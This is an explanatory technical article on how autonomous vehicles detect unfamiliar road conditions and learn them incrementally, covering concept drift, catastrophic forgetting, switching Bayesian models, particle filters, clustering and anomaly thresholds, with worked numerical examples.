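# Continual learning in autonomous vehicles: how a vehicle detects unfamiliar road conditions and learns them without retraining from scratch

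## Why a trained vehicle meets conditions it has not learned

Continual learning means adding knowledge to a trained model in stages, from new data, without retraining it from scratch. Some researchers call it incremental or lifelong learning. In an autonomous vehicle, the model may recognise objects in camera images, forecast how other road users will move, or plan the vehicle's path. Engineers usually train such a model on a fixed collection of recorded driving and then install it in the vehicle, where its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Road conditions, however, change as road crews move lanes, snow covers the markings, and new kinds of vehicle join the traffic.

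Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues (2021) built their survey, *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems*, around this mismatch. They argued that a frozen model cannot cope with every driving scenario because no training set contains them all, so a self-driving car needs a method that detects new scenarios and adapts to them as it drives. Most of the survey's vocabulary is still in use, but its expectation that cars would learn during the drive has held up less well.

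### How roads change

An environment is non-stationary when the statistics of what the vehicle senses, or the right response to it, change over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. Data arrive as a stream of pairs (X, y), where X is an input such as a camera image and y is the correct answer for it, such as the name of an object. At time t, each pair comes from a probability distribution p_t(X, y). If that distribution differs between two moments, concept drift has occurred. Since p(X, y) = p(X) · p(y|X), the change can be in the inputs, in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, or in both.

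Snow mainly changes p(X), the distribution of inputs. A pedestrian in falling snow should still be labeled a pedestrian, and the vehicle must still give way, but the image looks unlike those in a training set from dry summers.

A lane closed by cones changes p(y|X), the probability of each output given the input. Suppose a lane-keeping model receives only the lane markings and the vehicle's position on a map. With the same inputs, the correct action is to drive straight on Monday but to change lanes on Tuesday, when a road crew is working ahead. A model that also receives the camera image can distinguish the two days, so for that model the closure is partly a change of input. Cerqueira and colleagues note that the categories overlap, and snow is an example because it changes the input and also lowers the right speed by making the road slippery.

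The third kind of change is a category missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar species of animal on the road. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) says that classical machine learning makes a closed-world assumption, which is that every class encountered in use has already appeared in training. When this assumption fails, a classifier with a fixed list of labels has no correct label to choose.

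*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) adds a practical difference between snow and the animal. Bad weather changes the whole image, while the objects in it keep their familiar labels. A new kind of object usually occupies a small part of an image that otherwise looks ordinary, so a detector that gives the whole image a single score can easily miss it.

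A vehicle can detect a change in its inputs on its own, without labels, by comparing new sensor data with old. Detecting a change in the right response typically requires labelled data, as Cerqueira and colleagues point out. On the road, this means some evidence of what the right response was, such as a correction by a human driver or an annotation that may arrive days later.

Changes also differ in pace:

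- **Sudden.** A crew repaints a junction overnight, and the old layout is gone by morning.
- **Gradual.** Old and new conditions coexist for a time and the new one becomes more common, as when electric scooters spread through a city. Many authors separate this from *incremental* change, in which one condition slides into another with no clear boundary, as when lane markings wear away.
- **Recurring.** A condition returns after an absence. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as its example, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) takes the return of the old condition after an interval as the mark that sets this type apart from gradual change.

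Conditions that recur, such as seasonal snow, are a particular problem for continual learning. If a model adapts to summer by overwriting what it learned about snow, snow will be unfamiliar to it again in December.

### Novel state, anomaly, sensor fault and hazard

Discussions of unfamiliar road conditions often confuse four things that can occur separately and call for different reactions. A novel state is a situation that the vehicle's learned model does not cover, whether or not it is dangerous. An anomaly, or abnormality, is an observation that differs from the model's prediction by more than a set threshold. A sensor fault is a defect in the measuring equipment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm.

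A shop window display unlike anything in the training data is a novel state, but the vehicle's forecasts of its own motion remain accurate and nobody is at risk. Liu and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should disregard novel objects in the shops along a street because they do not affect driving.

Satellite positioning can produce harmless anomalies. Tall buildings block and reflect the signals, which can make the estimated position jump briefly by more than the threshold allows. This can happen on a street the vehicle drives daily, even when the receiver is working as designed. The jump endangers no one if the vehicle is steering by its lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances).

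A fault can be present without an anomaly. If a wheel encoder, the sensor that counts wheel rotations, jams at zero while the vehicle is parked, its reading still matches the model's prediction of zero. The anomaly appears only when the vehicle starts moving.

Of the four, a hazard on its own is the most familiar to human drivers. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a car, a risky but known scenario. The training data may contain many such cases and all the sensors may work, and every prediction is correct until the pedestrian emerges.

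An anomaly detector therefore flags what is unfamiliar, which is not necessarily what is dangerous. Whether it flags an event also depends on which signals it monitors. *Self-Awareness In Intelligent Vehicles* (Kanapram, Marin-Plaza and colleagues, 2020) reports tests with two small research vehicles in which a pedestrian crossing stood out in motor power and velocity but not in position.

Safety standards took some time to recognise that a vehicle can be hazardous without malfunctioning. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares how two of them define a hazard. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines it as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so the analysis starts from a departure from the design. ISO 21448, published in 2022, ties the hazard to the behaviour of the whole vehicle and adds functional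 insufficiencies, which are incomplete specifications or technical limits. Robotaxis in San Francisco show why this addition was necessary. One drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Others stopped moving to avoid a crash, and this cautious design created a different hazard by obstructing emergency crews.

ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. The aim is to reduce risk in the two hazardous areas (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). The shop window belongs to the fourth area, unknown and not hazardous, and a learning system that treats everything unfamiliar as urgent will spend much of its effort on such scenarios.

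Whether a condition is new depends on the particular model and its training data. Schmidt and colleagues criticise an earlier classification for listing traffic jams as an anomaly, because the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler had on the market operated only in traffic jams. By their definition, a case stops being a corner case once the training set includes it. Familiar things can also form a new combination, as in Liu and colleagues' example of a deer in a crowded city street.

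### Why new data alone is not enough

A developer can respond to a changed road by pooling the old recordings with the new ones and training the model again from the beginning. This training minimizes L_old + L_new, where L_old and L_new are the model's errors on the old and new data. Including the old data protects old abilities, but every update requires training on the whole collection. Shaheen and colleagues judged repeated full training infeasible where computing resources are limited, as they are on board a vehicle. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2019) lists further obstacles: the original data may no longer exist, the developer may have lost the right to use them, or they may be too large to store.

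These objections matter less for a company with a data centre, which still has to decide how often to retrain and on how much data. *AdaptAV* (2026), which repeatedly retrains a vehicle's vision model with support from the cloud, reports a trade-off in how long to wait between retrainings. A long wait makes each retraining needlessly slow, while a short one may leave the model too little data to learn from.

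The alternative that takes less computation is to continue training the existing weights on only the new data, which reduces L_new but ignores L_old. A neural network uses largely the same weights for old and new situations. Each training step changes them to reduce the error on the new examples, even if this ruins the response to an old one. This loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

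A model that learns from images in sequence can become biased towards driving straight within a single drive, because a long straight road produces many images where the correct steering angle is close to zero. Shaheen and colleagues describe a lane-keeping network whose designers stored examples of left turns, right turns and straight driving separately for this reason.

Recent planners have the same weakness on a larger scale. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied PlanTF, a learned planner that uses information about surrounding objects to plan the vehicle's path. They trained it further on seven groups of recorded scenarios, one group after another. Before these updates, it passed 32 of 56 simulated test scenarios. In the main run, after updates that could change every weight, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed only 4 that it had previously failed. Forgetting may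 not explain the whole decline, because across the PlanTF runs, the average drop in performance on a group was already present immediately after training on that group, before training on later groups could erase anything.

The stability-plasticity dilemma is the trade-off between keeping old knowledge (stability) and taking in new knowledge (plasticity). A frozen model keeps what it has learned but learns nothing new, while a model trained without restriction on new data learns readily but retains little of the old. Every remedy for forgetting falls between these extremes. Choosing where is partly a guess because, as Lesort and colleagues observe, it is almost impossible to know in advance which memories will matter later.

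The same paper states that an undetected shift in the data will "irrevocably lead to forgetting". This is true of a model that keeps learning during the shift. A frozen model does not forget, but it may give wrong answers for as long as the new conditions last. In either case, the vehicle first needs a way to detect that conditions have changed.

### Self-awareness in the engineering sense

One line of engineering research uses "self-awareness" to mean a system's ability to predict its own states and detect when those predictions fail. The term does not imply consciousness. *Just aware enough* (2026), which proposes ways of evaluating awareness in artificial systems, uses a similarly minimal sense, in which a system monitors its own physical states and responds to them, for instance by detecting a discrepancy between its expected and actual states. Kanapram and colleagues divide this self-monitoring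 into checks on hardware (whether a sensor or motor is malfunctioning), software (whether messages arrive on time) and behaviour (whether the vehicle is carrying out its manoeuvre as usual). The behavioural checks are the ones relevant to unfamiliar roads.

The example used throughout is iCab (Intelligent Campus Automobile), a small research vehicle. In *Learning Self-Awareness for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues (2020) had a human operator drive it repeatedly around a building on a rectangular route while it recorded its position and camera view. They built a model of normal patrol from these laps, then tested it on two situations the laps did not contain: a U-turn in front of a pedestrian, and an emergency stop to let pedestrians cross. The model made predictions and indicated when they failed, but did not drive the vehicle. The setting is far simpler than a city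 street, which makes every part of the problem easier to see, because it is clear what the vehicle has learned (four sides and four corners) and what it has not.

### From a failed prediction to a new release

Dealing with an unfamiliar condition takes eight steps, which then repeat with the updated model. The table shows these steps for an imagined emergency stop on the patrol route.

| Step | What happens | On the patrol route | Where |
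|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | The model forecasts the next sensor readings | The vehicle should continue along the side of the building | On the vehicle |
| Compare | Software computes the difference between reading and forecast, the *innovation* | The speed falls to zero halfway along | On the vehicle |
| Flag | A difference above the threshold counts as an anomaly | The stop raises a flag | On the vehicle |
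| Act safely | The vehicle chooses a low-risk response | It waits until the path is clear | On the vehicle |
| Select data | Software or engineers pick the recordings worth learning from | They keep the seconds around the stop and discard the routine laps | Begins on the vehicle, ends offline |
| Learn | Training adds the new situation to the model | The model gains a "stopped for a pedestrian" state | Offline |
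| Test | Engineers check new and old abilities | They try the model on stops and on ordinary laps | Offline |
| Release | The new version replaces the one in service, if it is better | The vehicle goes back on patrol with the new model | Decision offline, installation on the vehicle |

The vehicle must take the fourth step without waiting for the sixth, because it does not yet know what it has met when it flags something unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues propose that a self-driving car slow down or stop by default when it meets a novel object. This default can cause problems of its own, as the obstruction of emergency crews in San Francisco shows. Commercial systems also check the planned path independently of the component that proposed it. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi operator, describes a separate layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

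Selecting which data to learn from matters because most driving is routine. Shaheen and colleagues named collecting and labelling useful data among the main obstacles to continual learning in real machines, along with limited hardware and the risk that one corrupted learning experience damages everything built on it.

In the "Learn" row, practice has moved away from the hopes of 2021. The survey emphasized methods that adapt during the drive, including a steering system that could adjust to a new road after a few minutes of human driving. It also described a scheme that collected a vehicle's mistakes on the road and trained on them offline to avoid forgetting, and current work on driving planners is closer to this second approach. Li and colleagues define an update after deployment as an offline update of the deployed checkpoint, the version of the model now in service, with no learning on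 the vehicle. Their benchmark simulates such updates from recorded drives, so it does not document what any operator does. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also suggests an offline approach, since it presents the driving system and a realistic simulator for training and testing it as parts of one process of continuous improvement.

When a model learns offline, engineers can test it before it carries passengers. Open-loop tests compare the planner's output with recorded driving. In closed-loop tests, the planner drives in a simulation where its own actions determine what happens next. Waymo reports that replaying recorded data is not enough by itself.

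When deciding whether to release an update, Li and colleagues ask whether it outperforms the version in service and which scenarios it gets wrong that the current version handles. An iCab model that has learned to predict the emergency stop but no longer predicts the ordinary turn at the corner of the building fails on the second question, however well it predicts the new stops.

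## Building a predictive model from the vehicle's own sensors

A vehicle needs a model that makes predictions before it can detect a failed one. Carlo Regazzoni, Lucio Marcenaro, David Martín Gómez and colleagues at the University of Genoa and Carlos III University of Madrid have developed a way to learn such a model from recordings of the vehicle's own sensors, without labels or hand-written rules for normal driving. *Learning Switching Models for Abnormality Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Baydoun, Campo and colleagues, 2018) set out the basic design, which switches among simple motion filters, each valid in one part of the space the vehicle moves through. Later papers replaced several components, but a doctoral thesis from the two universities, *Imitation learning in multi-sensor self-aware autonomous systems* (Alemaw, 2025), still used the same overall design.

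Software builds the model offline from recordings of normal driving. It describes each moment by position and velocity, groups similar moments, and counts how often one group follows another. The model can then make predictions while the vehicle drives.

### Generalized states

These models are built from small amounts of recorded data. In experiments by Kanapram and colleagues, one iCab vehicle followed another for four laps of a course about 38 by 33 metres. The researchers used lidar odometry, which estimates movement by comparing successive laser scans, to track the vehicles' positions because the surrounding buildings interfered with satellite positioning. The vehicles also recorded steering angle, wheel speed and motor power.

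A vehicle's current position is not enough to predict its next one, because a vehicle at a given point on the patrol route could be heading east or west, or standing still. Alemaw explains this problem through the Markov assumption, which states that the next state depends only on the present one. Most filters rely on this assumption, but position alone violates it because earlier positions contain information about speed and direction. Adding velocity to the state makes the assumption a reasonable approximation.

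A generalized state is therefore a quantity together with its time derivatives:

X̃ = [x, ẋ, ẍ, …, x⁽ᴸ⁾]

Here x is the quantity, ẋ is its rate of change, ẍ is the rate of change of ẋ, and L is the order of the highest derivative included. Each derivative is the difference between two successive values divided by the sampling interval Δ, so ẋ(k) = (x(k) − x(k−1)) / Δ at time step k. The iCab models use L = 1, which for a vehicle on flat ground gives two coordinates and two velocities, [x, y, ẋ, ẏ]. The same method works for other signals, and Kanapram and colleagues also built models from pairs such as steering angle and motor power, each with its rate of change.

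In *Incremental Learning of Abnormalities in Autonomous Systems*, Zaal, Iqbal and colleagues simplify the model by leaving out acceleration. They justify this by the high sampling rate, since velocity has little time to change between measurements if they arrive every tenth of a second or so.

### A filter that predicts no motion

In this field, a filter is an algorithm that estimates a system's state and updates the estimate as noisy measurements arrive. The general form, the Bayes filter, keeps a probability distribution over possible states, uses a motion model to predict how that distribution will change, and corrects the prediction with the next measurement. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the Kalman filter and the particle filter as specific implementations of the Bayes filter. A Kalman filter stores the distribution as a mean and a covariance (a measure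 of spread), and is optimal when the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian. A particle filter stores a set of weighted guesses, called particles, and can represent distributions of any shape.

The Genoa–Madrid method starts with a Kalman filter whose deliberately crude motion model predicts that the vehicle will stay where it is, apart from small random fluctuations. *Learning Multi-Modal Self-Awareness Models for Autonomous Vehicles from Human Driving* (2018) calls this filter "unmotivated", and Zaal and colleagues call it a "null force" model, meaning that nothing pushes the vehicle.

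For a vehicle on patrol, the filter's prediction is almost always wrong, but the error can be used to calculate the vehicle's velocity. Suppose the filter predicts that a vehicle at x = 10.00 m will still be there 0.11 s later, but the next measurement is 10.22 m. Dividing the 0.22 m error by the 0.11 s interval gives the vehicle's velocity, 2.0 m/s. Running the filter over a whole recording therefore gives a velocity for every position, which is why Kanapram and colleagues describe generalized states as pairs of a state and an error.

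The conversion is exact only if the filter uses each measurement as its new position estimate. A Kalman filter normally moves its estimate only part of the way towards a measurement, so a filter that predicts no motion lags behind a moving vehicle. At constant speed, its error settles at the distance travelled per step divided by the filter's gain, which is the fraction of the error it corrects at each step. With a gain of 0.8, the conversion would overstate the speed by a quarter.

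Subtracting successive positions would be a simpler way to get the velocities, but using a filter allows the same procedure to be repeated with a better filter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat the no-motion filter as model zero. Its errors supply the data for model one, and the errors of later models can supply the data for further models.

The term "null force" has two meanings in this literature. Slavic, Marin and colleagues use it in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection Using a Generalized Markov Jump Particle Filter* for a filter that predicts unchanged velocity, which is closer to Newton's first law. That filter's errors reveal turning and acceleration instead of velocity.

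### Grouping moments into super-states

After this pass, the recording is a cloud of points in four dimensions. A clustering algorithm divides the cloud into groups of points with similar positions and velocities. Each group becomes a super-state, a region of the state space where the rule of motion is that the vehicle moves at the group's average velocity.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a self-organizing map for this step, which has a fixed number of nodes arranged on a grid, usually two-dimensional. Each node also has a position in the data space. For every data point, the algorithm finds the nearest node and moves that node and its neighbours on the grid towards the point. After many points, the nodes have spread over the regions where data are common.

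The measure of "nearest" matters, because a difference in metres and a difference in metres per second have no natural exchange rate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set

d² = β · (difference in position)² + α · (difference in velocity)²

with α + β = 1 and α larger than β. If α is 0.8, two points one metre apart with the same velocity have a distance of about 0.45, while two points in the same place whose velocities differ by 1 m/s have a distance of about 0.89. The map therefore tends to group stretches of road on which the vehicle moves alike. On the rectangular patrol route it produced 115 super-states. They were unevenly spread: the paper's breakdown by zone lists 24 on one side of the building and 5 on another.

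Later work from the group mostly uses growing neural gas, an algorithm from the mid-1990s. Its nodes do not sit on a grid. They have links to one another, which the algorithm creates and deletes as it learns. Fritzke, in *A Growing Neural Gas Network Learns Topologies*, gives the procedure, which starts from two nodes at random positions and then repeats these steps:

1. Take a data point and find the nearest node and the second-nearest node.
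2. Add one to the age of every link attached to the nearest node.
3. Add the squared distance between the data point and the nearest node to that node's running error total.
4. Move the nearest node a fraction of the way towards the data point, and move the nodes linked to it by a much smaller fraction.
5. If a link already joins the nearest and second-nearest nodes, reset its age to zero. If not, create one.
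6. Delete links older than a maximum age, and any node left without links.
7. After every fixed number of data points, find the node with the largest error total, and among its linked neighbours the one with the largest total. Insert a new node halfway between the two, link it to both, and delete the old link between them. Reduce both error totals, and start the new node with the reduced total of the worst node.
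8. Shrink all error totals slightly, so that recent errors count for more.
9. Stop if the network has reached a chosen size or accuracy. Otherwise return to step 1.

In one of Fritzke's demonstrations, the nearest node moved 20% of the way towards each data point and its neighbours moved 0.6%. Links expired at an age of 50, and the algorithm added a new node after every 100 data points. With those settings, a node at a velocity of (1.0, 0) m/s moves to (1.2, 0) when it is the nearest node to a data point at (2.0, 0).

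Step 4 moves nodes toward the data. As nodes move, some linked nodes are no longer close, and ageing removes the links between them. The error totals show where the network is too coarse. If a single node represents a whole corner of the patrol route, the velocities at the start and end of the turn are both far from it. Its error total therefore rises quickly, and the algorithm is likely to insert the next node there.

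Kanapram and colleagues preferred growing neural gas because a self-organizing map needs the number of clusters in advance. Growing neural gas, Fritzke's algorithm, also keeps its settings constant, so it can go on learning for as long as data arrive, whereas a self-organizing map relies on settings that decay during training. But as Alemaw points out, someone must still decide when the network stops growing, which requires detailed knowledge of the data, and the algorithm has many other parameters that may need adjusting for each scenario. Zaal and colleagues look for the smallest number of clusters that still gives maximum accuracy in detecting abnormalities. They justify this by free energy, a score that rises with a model's complexity and falls with its accuracy.

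Ravanbakhsh and colleagues clustered position and velocity together, while Kanapram and colleagues ran one network on the positions and another on the velocities. Kanapram and colleagues call each resulting node a letter, and each pair of letters that occurs at the same moment a word, which serves as a super-state. For example, a position letter for the north side of the building and a velocity letter for "east at 2 m/s" would form one word. Separate clustering avoids weighing metres against metres per second, but it requires an extra step to find out which letters occur together.

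### Counting the transitions

Once every moment in the recording has a super-state, the recording becomes a sequence of labels, such as 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9. The probability of moving from super-state i to super-state j is a matter of counting:

T(i, j) = (number of times j came directly after i) / (number of times anything came directly after i)

The table of these probabilities is the transition matrix. The largest entry in a row is often the probability of staying in the same region, because a vehicle usually does so from one measurement to the next.

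A single transition matrix doesn't account for how long the vehicle has been in a super-state. Suppose that on four laps the vehicle spent 9, 10, 10 and 11 time steps in super-state 7 before moving to super-state 8. It left on 4 of those 40 steps, so the matrix gives a 10% chance of leaving at every step. The chance is the same when the vehicle has just arrived as when it has been there for ten steps, although it never left before the ninth step on any recorded lap.

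For the Genoa–Madrid models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore compute a separate matrix for each time t already spent in the super-state. In the example, the probability of leaving is zero for the first eight steps, then 1 in 4 at the ninth, 2 in 3 at the tenth, and 1 at the eleventh. These matrices let a model represent a vehicle that has stayed too long. In the emergency-stop test, two super-states lasted longer than the model had predicted from the laps.

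Splitting the counts also leaves fewer examples for each estimate. The probability of 1 at the eleventh step is based on one lap. Plain counting assigns a probability of zero to any transition that never occurred in the recordings, even if it would be harmless.

### The complete model

The super-states, their rules of motion and the transition matrices form a switching dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. The dynamic version repeats the diagram at each time step and adds arrows from one step to the next. Here, each time step has three levels: the measurement at the bottom, the continuous state (position and velocity) above it, and the super-state at the top. The network is "switching" because the continuous state follows a different rule of motion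 when the super-state changes.

Two equations describe the lower levels. In the form given by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the motion equation is

X(k+1) = A X(k) + B U(S(k)) + w(k)

and the measurement equation is

Z(k) = H X(k) + ν(k)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | The number of the time step; steps are Δ seconds apart |
| X(k) | The generalized state [x, y, ẋ, ẏ] |
| S(k) | The super-state at step k |
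| U(S(k)) | The expected velocity in that super-state, with an x and a y component |
| A | A 4 × 4 matrix that keeps the position and sets the old velocity to zero |
| B | A 4 × 2 matrix that adds Δ · U to the position and enters U as the new velocity |
| w(k) | Random error in the motion model, Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Q |
| Z(k) | The measured position |
| H | A 2 × 4 matrix that picks the position out of the state |
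| ν(k) | Random error of the sensor, Gaussian with mean zero and covariance R |

Multiplied out for the x direction and without the noise, the motion equation says that the new position is x + Δ · u, where u is the expected velocity, and that the new velocity is u. The old velocity plays no direct part, because A deletes it. Setting U to zero gives back the filter that predicts no motion. (Kanapram and colleagues and Zaal and colleagues print B with zeros in its upper half. Combined with the same A, that version would leave the predicted position unchanged at every step.)

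Each super-state has a linear equation, but the model can still represent a curved route as a chain of short pieces, each with its own constant velocity.

### One cycle of the Markov jump particle filter

If the vehicle's software were told the current super-state, a single Kalman filter could do the rest. But it has to infer the super-state from noisy positions, and the possibilities multiply. With 115 super-states, a sequence of only three steps could take about 1.5 million forms, although the transition matrix rules out most of them. The Markov jump particle filter copes with this by following a limited number of guesses. Each particle holds one guess about the super-state and has its own Kalman filter for position and velocity. The division of labour follows from a rule of probability:

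p(S, X | Z) = p(S | Z) · p(X | S, Z)

The particles approximate the first factor, the probability of a super-state given the measurements. The Kalman filters compute the second, the distribution of the continuous state for a given super-state.

A full cycle runs as follows:

1. **Sample.** Each particle draws its next super-state at random, using the transition probabilities for its current super-state and the time already spent there.
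2. **Predict.** The particle's Kalman filter applies the motion equation with the expected velocity of its super-state.
3. **Update.** A new measurement arrives. The Kalman filter computes the innovation and corrects its estimate by a fraction of it.
4. **Reweight.** Particles whose predictions were close to the measurement gain weight, and the others lose it.
5. **Resample.** The filter copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights, so that the next cycle starts from the better guesses.

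Alemaw explains that without the last step, one particle ends up with nearly all the weight after some iterations, while the computer still spends time on the rest. A common check is the effective number of particles, 1 / Σw², where the weights w add up to 1. It equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

The best-known alternative for combining several motion models is the interacting multiple model filter, which blends the outputs of a bank of Kalman filters. Kanapram and colleagues note that its designers usually fix the number of models beforehand, and that its switching probabilities do not depend on the time spent in a state. Their version learns both the models and the time-dependent switching probabilities from data.

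The method is fast enough for a slow vehicle. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues timed one cycle of the position model, including the check for abnormalities, at 7.6 ms with 5 particles, 33.4 ms with 25 and 65.4 ms with 50. Position measurements arrived every 110 ms, so even with 50 particles the cycle finished before the next measurement. Fifty particles can be enough, although there are more than twice as many super-states, because only a few super-states are plausible successors at any moment and the particles gather around those.

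### One step with numbers

Let the sampling interval be 0.11 s, as in the iCab recordings. The vehicle is at (10.0, 5.0) m, and a particle has sampled a super-state with an expected velocity of (2.0, 0) m/s. The predicted position is

(10.0 + 0.11 × 2.0, 5.0 + 0.11 × 0) = (10.22, 5.0) m.

The sensor then reports (10.05, 5.0) m. The innovation is 10.05 − 10.22 = −0.17 m along x and zero along y, so the vehicle is 17 cm short of its predicted position. Dividing by 0.11 s gives a velocity about 1.55 m/s below the expected 2.0 m/s, or about 0.45 m/s. The no-motion filter gives the same velocity, since starting from exactly 10.0 m, its error would be 0.05 m over the same 0.11 s.

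The size of the correction depends on the noise in the prediction and in the sensor. Suppose the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.10 m and the sensor has one of 0.05 m. The gain is the prediction's share of the total variance, 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. The Kalman filter moves its estimate by 0.8 × (−0.17) = −0.136 m, from 10.22 m to about 10.08 m. The new estimate is much closer to the measurement than to the prediction because the sensor is more precise.

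A second particle starts at the same position, but its super-state has the vehicle moving at only 0.5 m/s. It predicts 10.055 m, so its innovation is −0.005 m. Under the same noise, the measurement is about 3.2 times as probable for the slow particle as for the fast one. If both began with equal weight, the slow particle now has a weight of 0.76 and the fast one 0.24, and the effective number of particles has dropped from 2 to about 1.6. After a few more slow measurements, resampling would probably eliminate the fast particle, in effect switching the filter to the slow super-state.

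This switch is possible only if the training laps included slow driving near that place, for example on the approach to a corner. They included none near the emergency stop, which occurs halfway along a side. Every super-state available there has the vehicle moving at patrol speed, so all the particles overshoot and resampling cannot select a better one. Whether an innovation of 17 cm should count as an anomaly depends on the threshold.

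### Where the model breaks

The equations assume that velocity is nearly constant within a super-state. This assumption causes little error on a straight at steady speed, but in a corner it causes a larger one, even when the vehicle drives exactly as it did in training. If one super-state covers 30 degrees of a turn taken at 2 m/s, the direction at either end differs from the average by 15 degrees. The velocity there is wrong by about 0.5 m/s, which shifts the predicted position by nearly 6 cm per step. Smaller super-states reduce the error but leave fewer recorded moments for estimating each one.

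Slavic and colleagues changed the rule of motion by giving each cluster a centre of rotation and an average speed. The predicted movement is at right angles to the line from that centre to the vehicle, so one cluster can follow a curve. They also cluster by turning angle and acceleration, so that they can trace an error to the kind of motion that caused it. This helps explain an anomaly, which the basic model does poorly because it has only a single position error.

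A more serious limit is the model's dependence on place. Coordinates are part of the super-state, so the model learns how the vehicle moves at particular spots. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that its super-states are sensitive to location, unlike those of their camera model. An identical building one street away would lie outside all 115 regions. There the software uses a dummy super-state with an expected velocity of zero, which amounts to starting again from the no-motion filter. The direction of travel matters too. In the U-turn test of Slavic and colleagues, the cluster-level error was very high in places where neither the turning nor the acceleration was unusual, because the vehicle was driving back along a familiar road and crossing the clusters in an order that did not occur in the training laps.

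A model of position also has no variable for other road users, so a pedestrian affects it only by making the vehicle brake or swerve, which is late for a warning. A different choice of sensor can give an earlier one. Zaal and colleagues applied the method to a small Lego robot that circled a course and met an obstacle. A model built from the robot's ultrasonic distance sensors registered the obstacle from the start of the test, about 35 time steps before the robot began to steer around it. Models built from its wheel encoders and from an overhead camera registered nothing unusual until the robot began to steer.

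The remaining weakness is limited evidence. In most of these experiments, a few laps of a single loop around a building define what is normal, so a lap at half the usual speed would produce large innovations even if it were safe. The experiments also don't show how the number of super-states would grow on a city's road network, where vehicles can take the same junction in several directions and at many speeds. Alemaw has since extended the construction to interacting vehicles and added data from KITTI, a public collection of road recordings, and from the driving simulator CARLA. But the thesis has only five recordings of one iCab overtaking another: three for training, one for validation and one for the test.

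## Turning prediction error into a novelty signal

When a measurement differs from the prediction, the vehicle's software has to decide whether the difference is ordinary noise or an anomaly. It reduces the difference to a single score and compares that score with a threshold. The score takes little computation for position, speed and steering angle. The threshold is harder to choose, because iCab's position model runs about nine tests a second, so even a small chance of a mistake on each test leads to frequent mistakes.

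### Scoring the error

The simplest score is the length of the innovation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define it as

Y(k) = d(Z(k), H X̂(k))

where Z(k) is the measured position, H X̂(k) is the predicted position and d is a weighted distance. Each particle makes its own prediction, so each has its own score. The software takes the median, which prevents a few particles with poor guesses from raising an alarm by themselves.

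A length in metres does not show how precise the prediction was. The *normalized innovation squared*, or NIS, allows for this:

NIS = eᵀ C⁻¹ e

Here e is the innovation and C is its covariance, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor. For a single coordinate, the NIS is the squared error divided by its variance. In the previous section's example, the vehicle was 0.17 m short of its predicted position and the two variances added up to 0.0125 m², so the NIS is 0.17² / 0.0125, or about 2.3.

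If the model is correct, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains, so engineers can set a threshold for any false-positive rate. For one coordinate, the NIS exceeds 3.84 in 5% of steps and 6.63 in 1%. For two coordinates, the limits are 5.99 and 9.21. A correct filter makes an error of at least 17 cm along one axis in about 13% of steps, so a shortfall of that size is unremarkable.

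Several of the Genoa–Madrid papers use the Hellinger distance instead, which compares two whole distributions:

λ = ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

θ = √(1 − λ)

Here p is the predicted distribution of the state, and q is the distribution inferred from the new measurement, given the sensor's noise. The Bhattacharyya coefficient λ measures how much they overlap. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they don't overlap, so θ ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

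If two Gaussians have the same standard deviation and their means are n standard deviations apart, √(pq) is a Gaussian of the same width, centred halfway between them and multiplied by exp(−n²/8). A Gaussian integrates to 1, so the integral is λ = exp(−n²/8).

| Distance between the means, in standard deviations | λ | Hellinger distance θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
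| 4 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.9998 |

Because the range is fixed, steering, motor power and position can be plotted on the same axis, as Kanapram and colleagues did. But an error of four standard deviations already scores near the maximum, so larger errors look almost the same.

A Hellinger distance is also easy to mistake for a probability. In the worked example, the standard deviation of the prediction (0.10 m) is twice that of the sensor (0.05 m), so θ is about 0.32 even when the measurement exactly matches the prediction. The 17 cm shortfall raises it to 0.71, which looks alarming even though the error passes the chi-square test. While the variances stay fixed, θ and the NIS rank errors in the same order. But θ has no standard table of limits, so its threshold has to be set from data.

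### Mean plus three standard deviations

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set the threshold at

ψ = E(d) + 3 √V(d)

where E is the mean, V is the variance, and d is the list of distances between neighbouring super-states. An observation farther than ψ from the known super-states lies outside the region where the model applies, and the software switches to the dummy super-state. The same number limits the innovation: if even the best-fitting model exceeds it, the method adds a new model.

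This threshold depends on how finely the clustering divides the route. More super-states on the same road would lie closer together and tighten the threshold, even if the vehicle's errors stayed the same. Zaal and colleagues instead apply the formula to the data inside each cluster, so the threshold allows larger deviations in clusters with widely scattered data.

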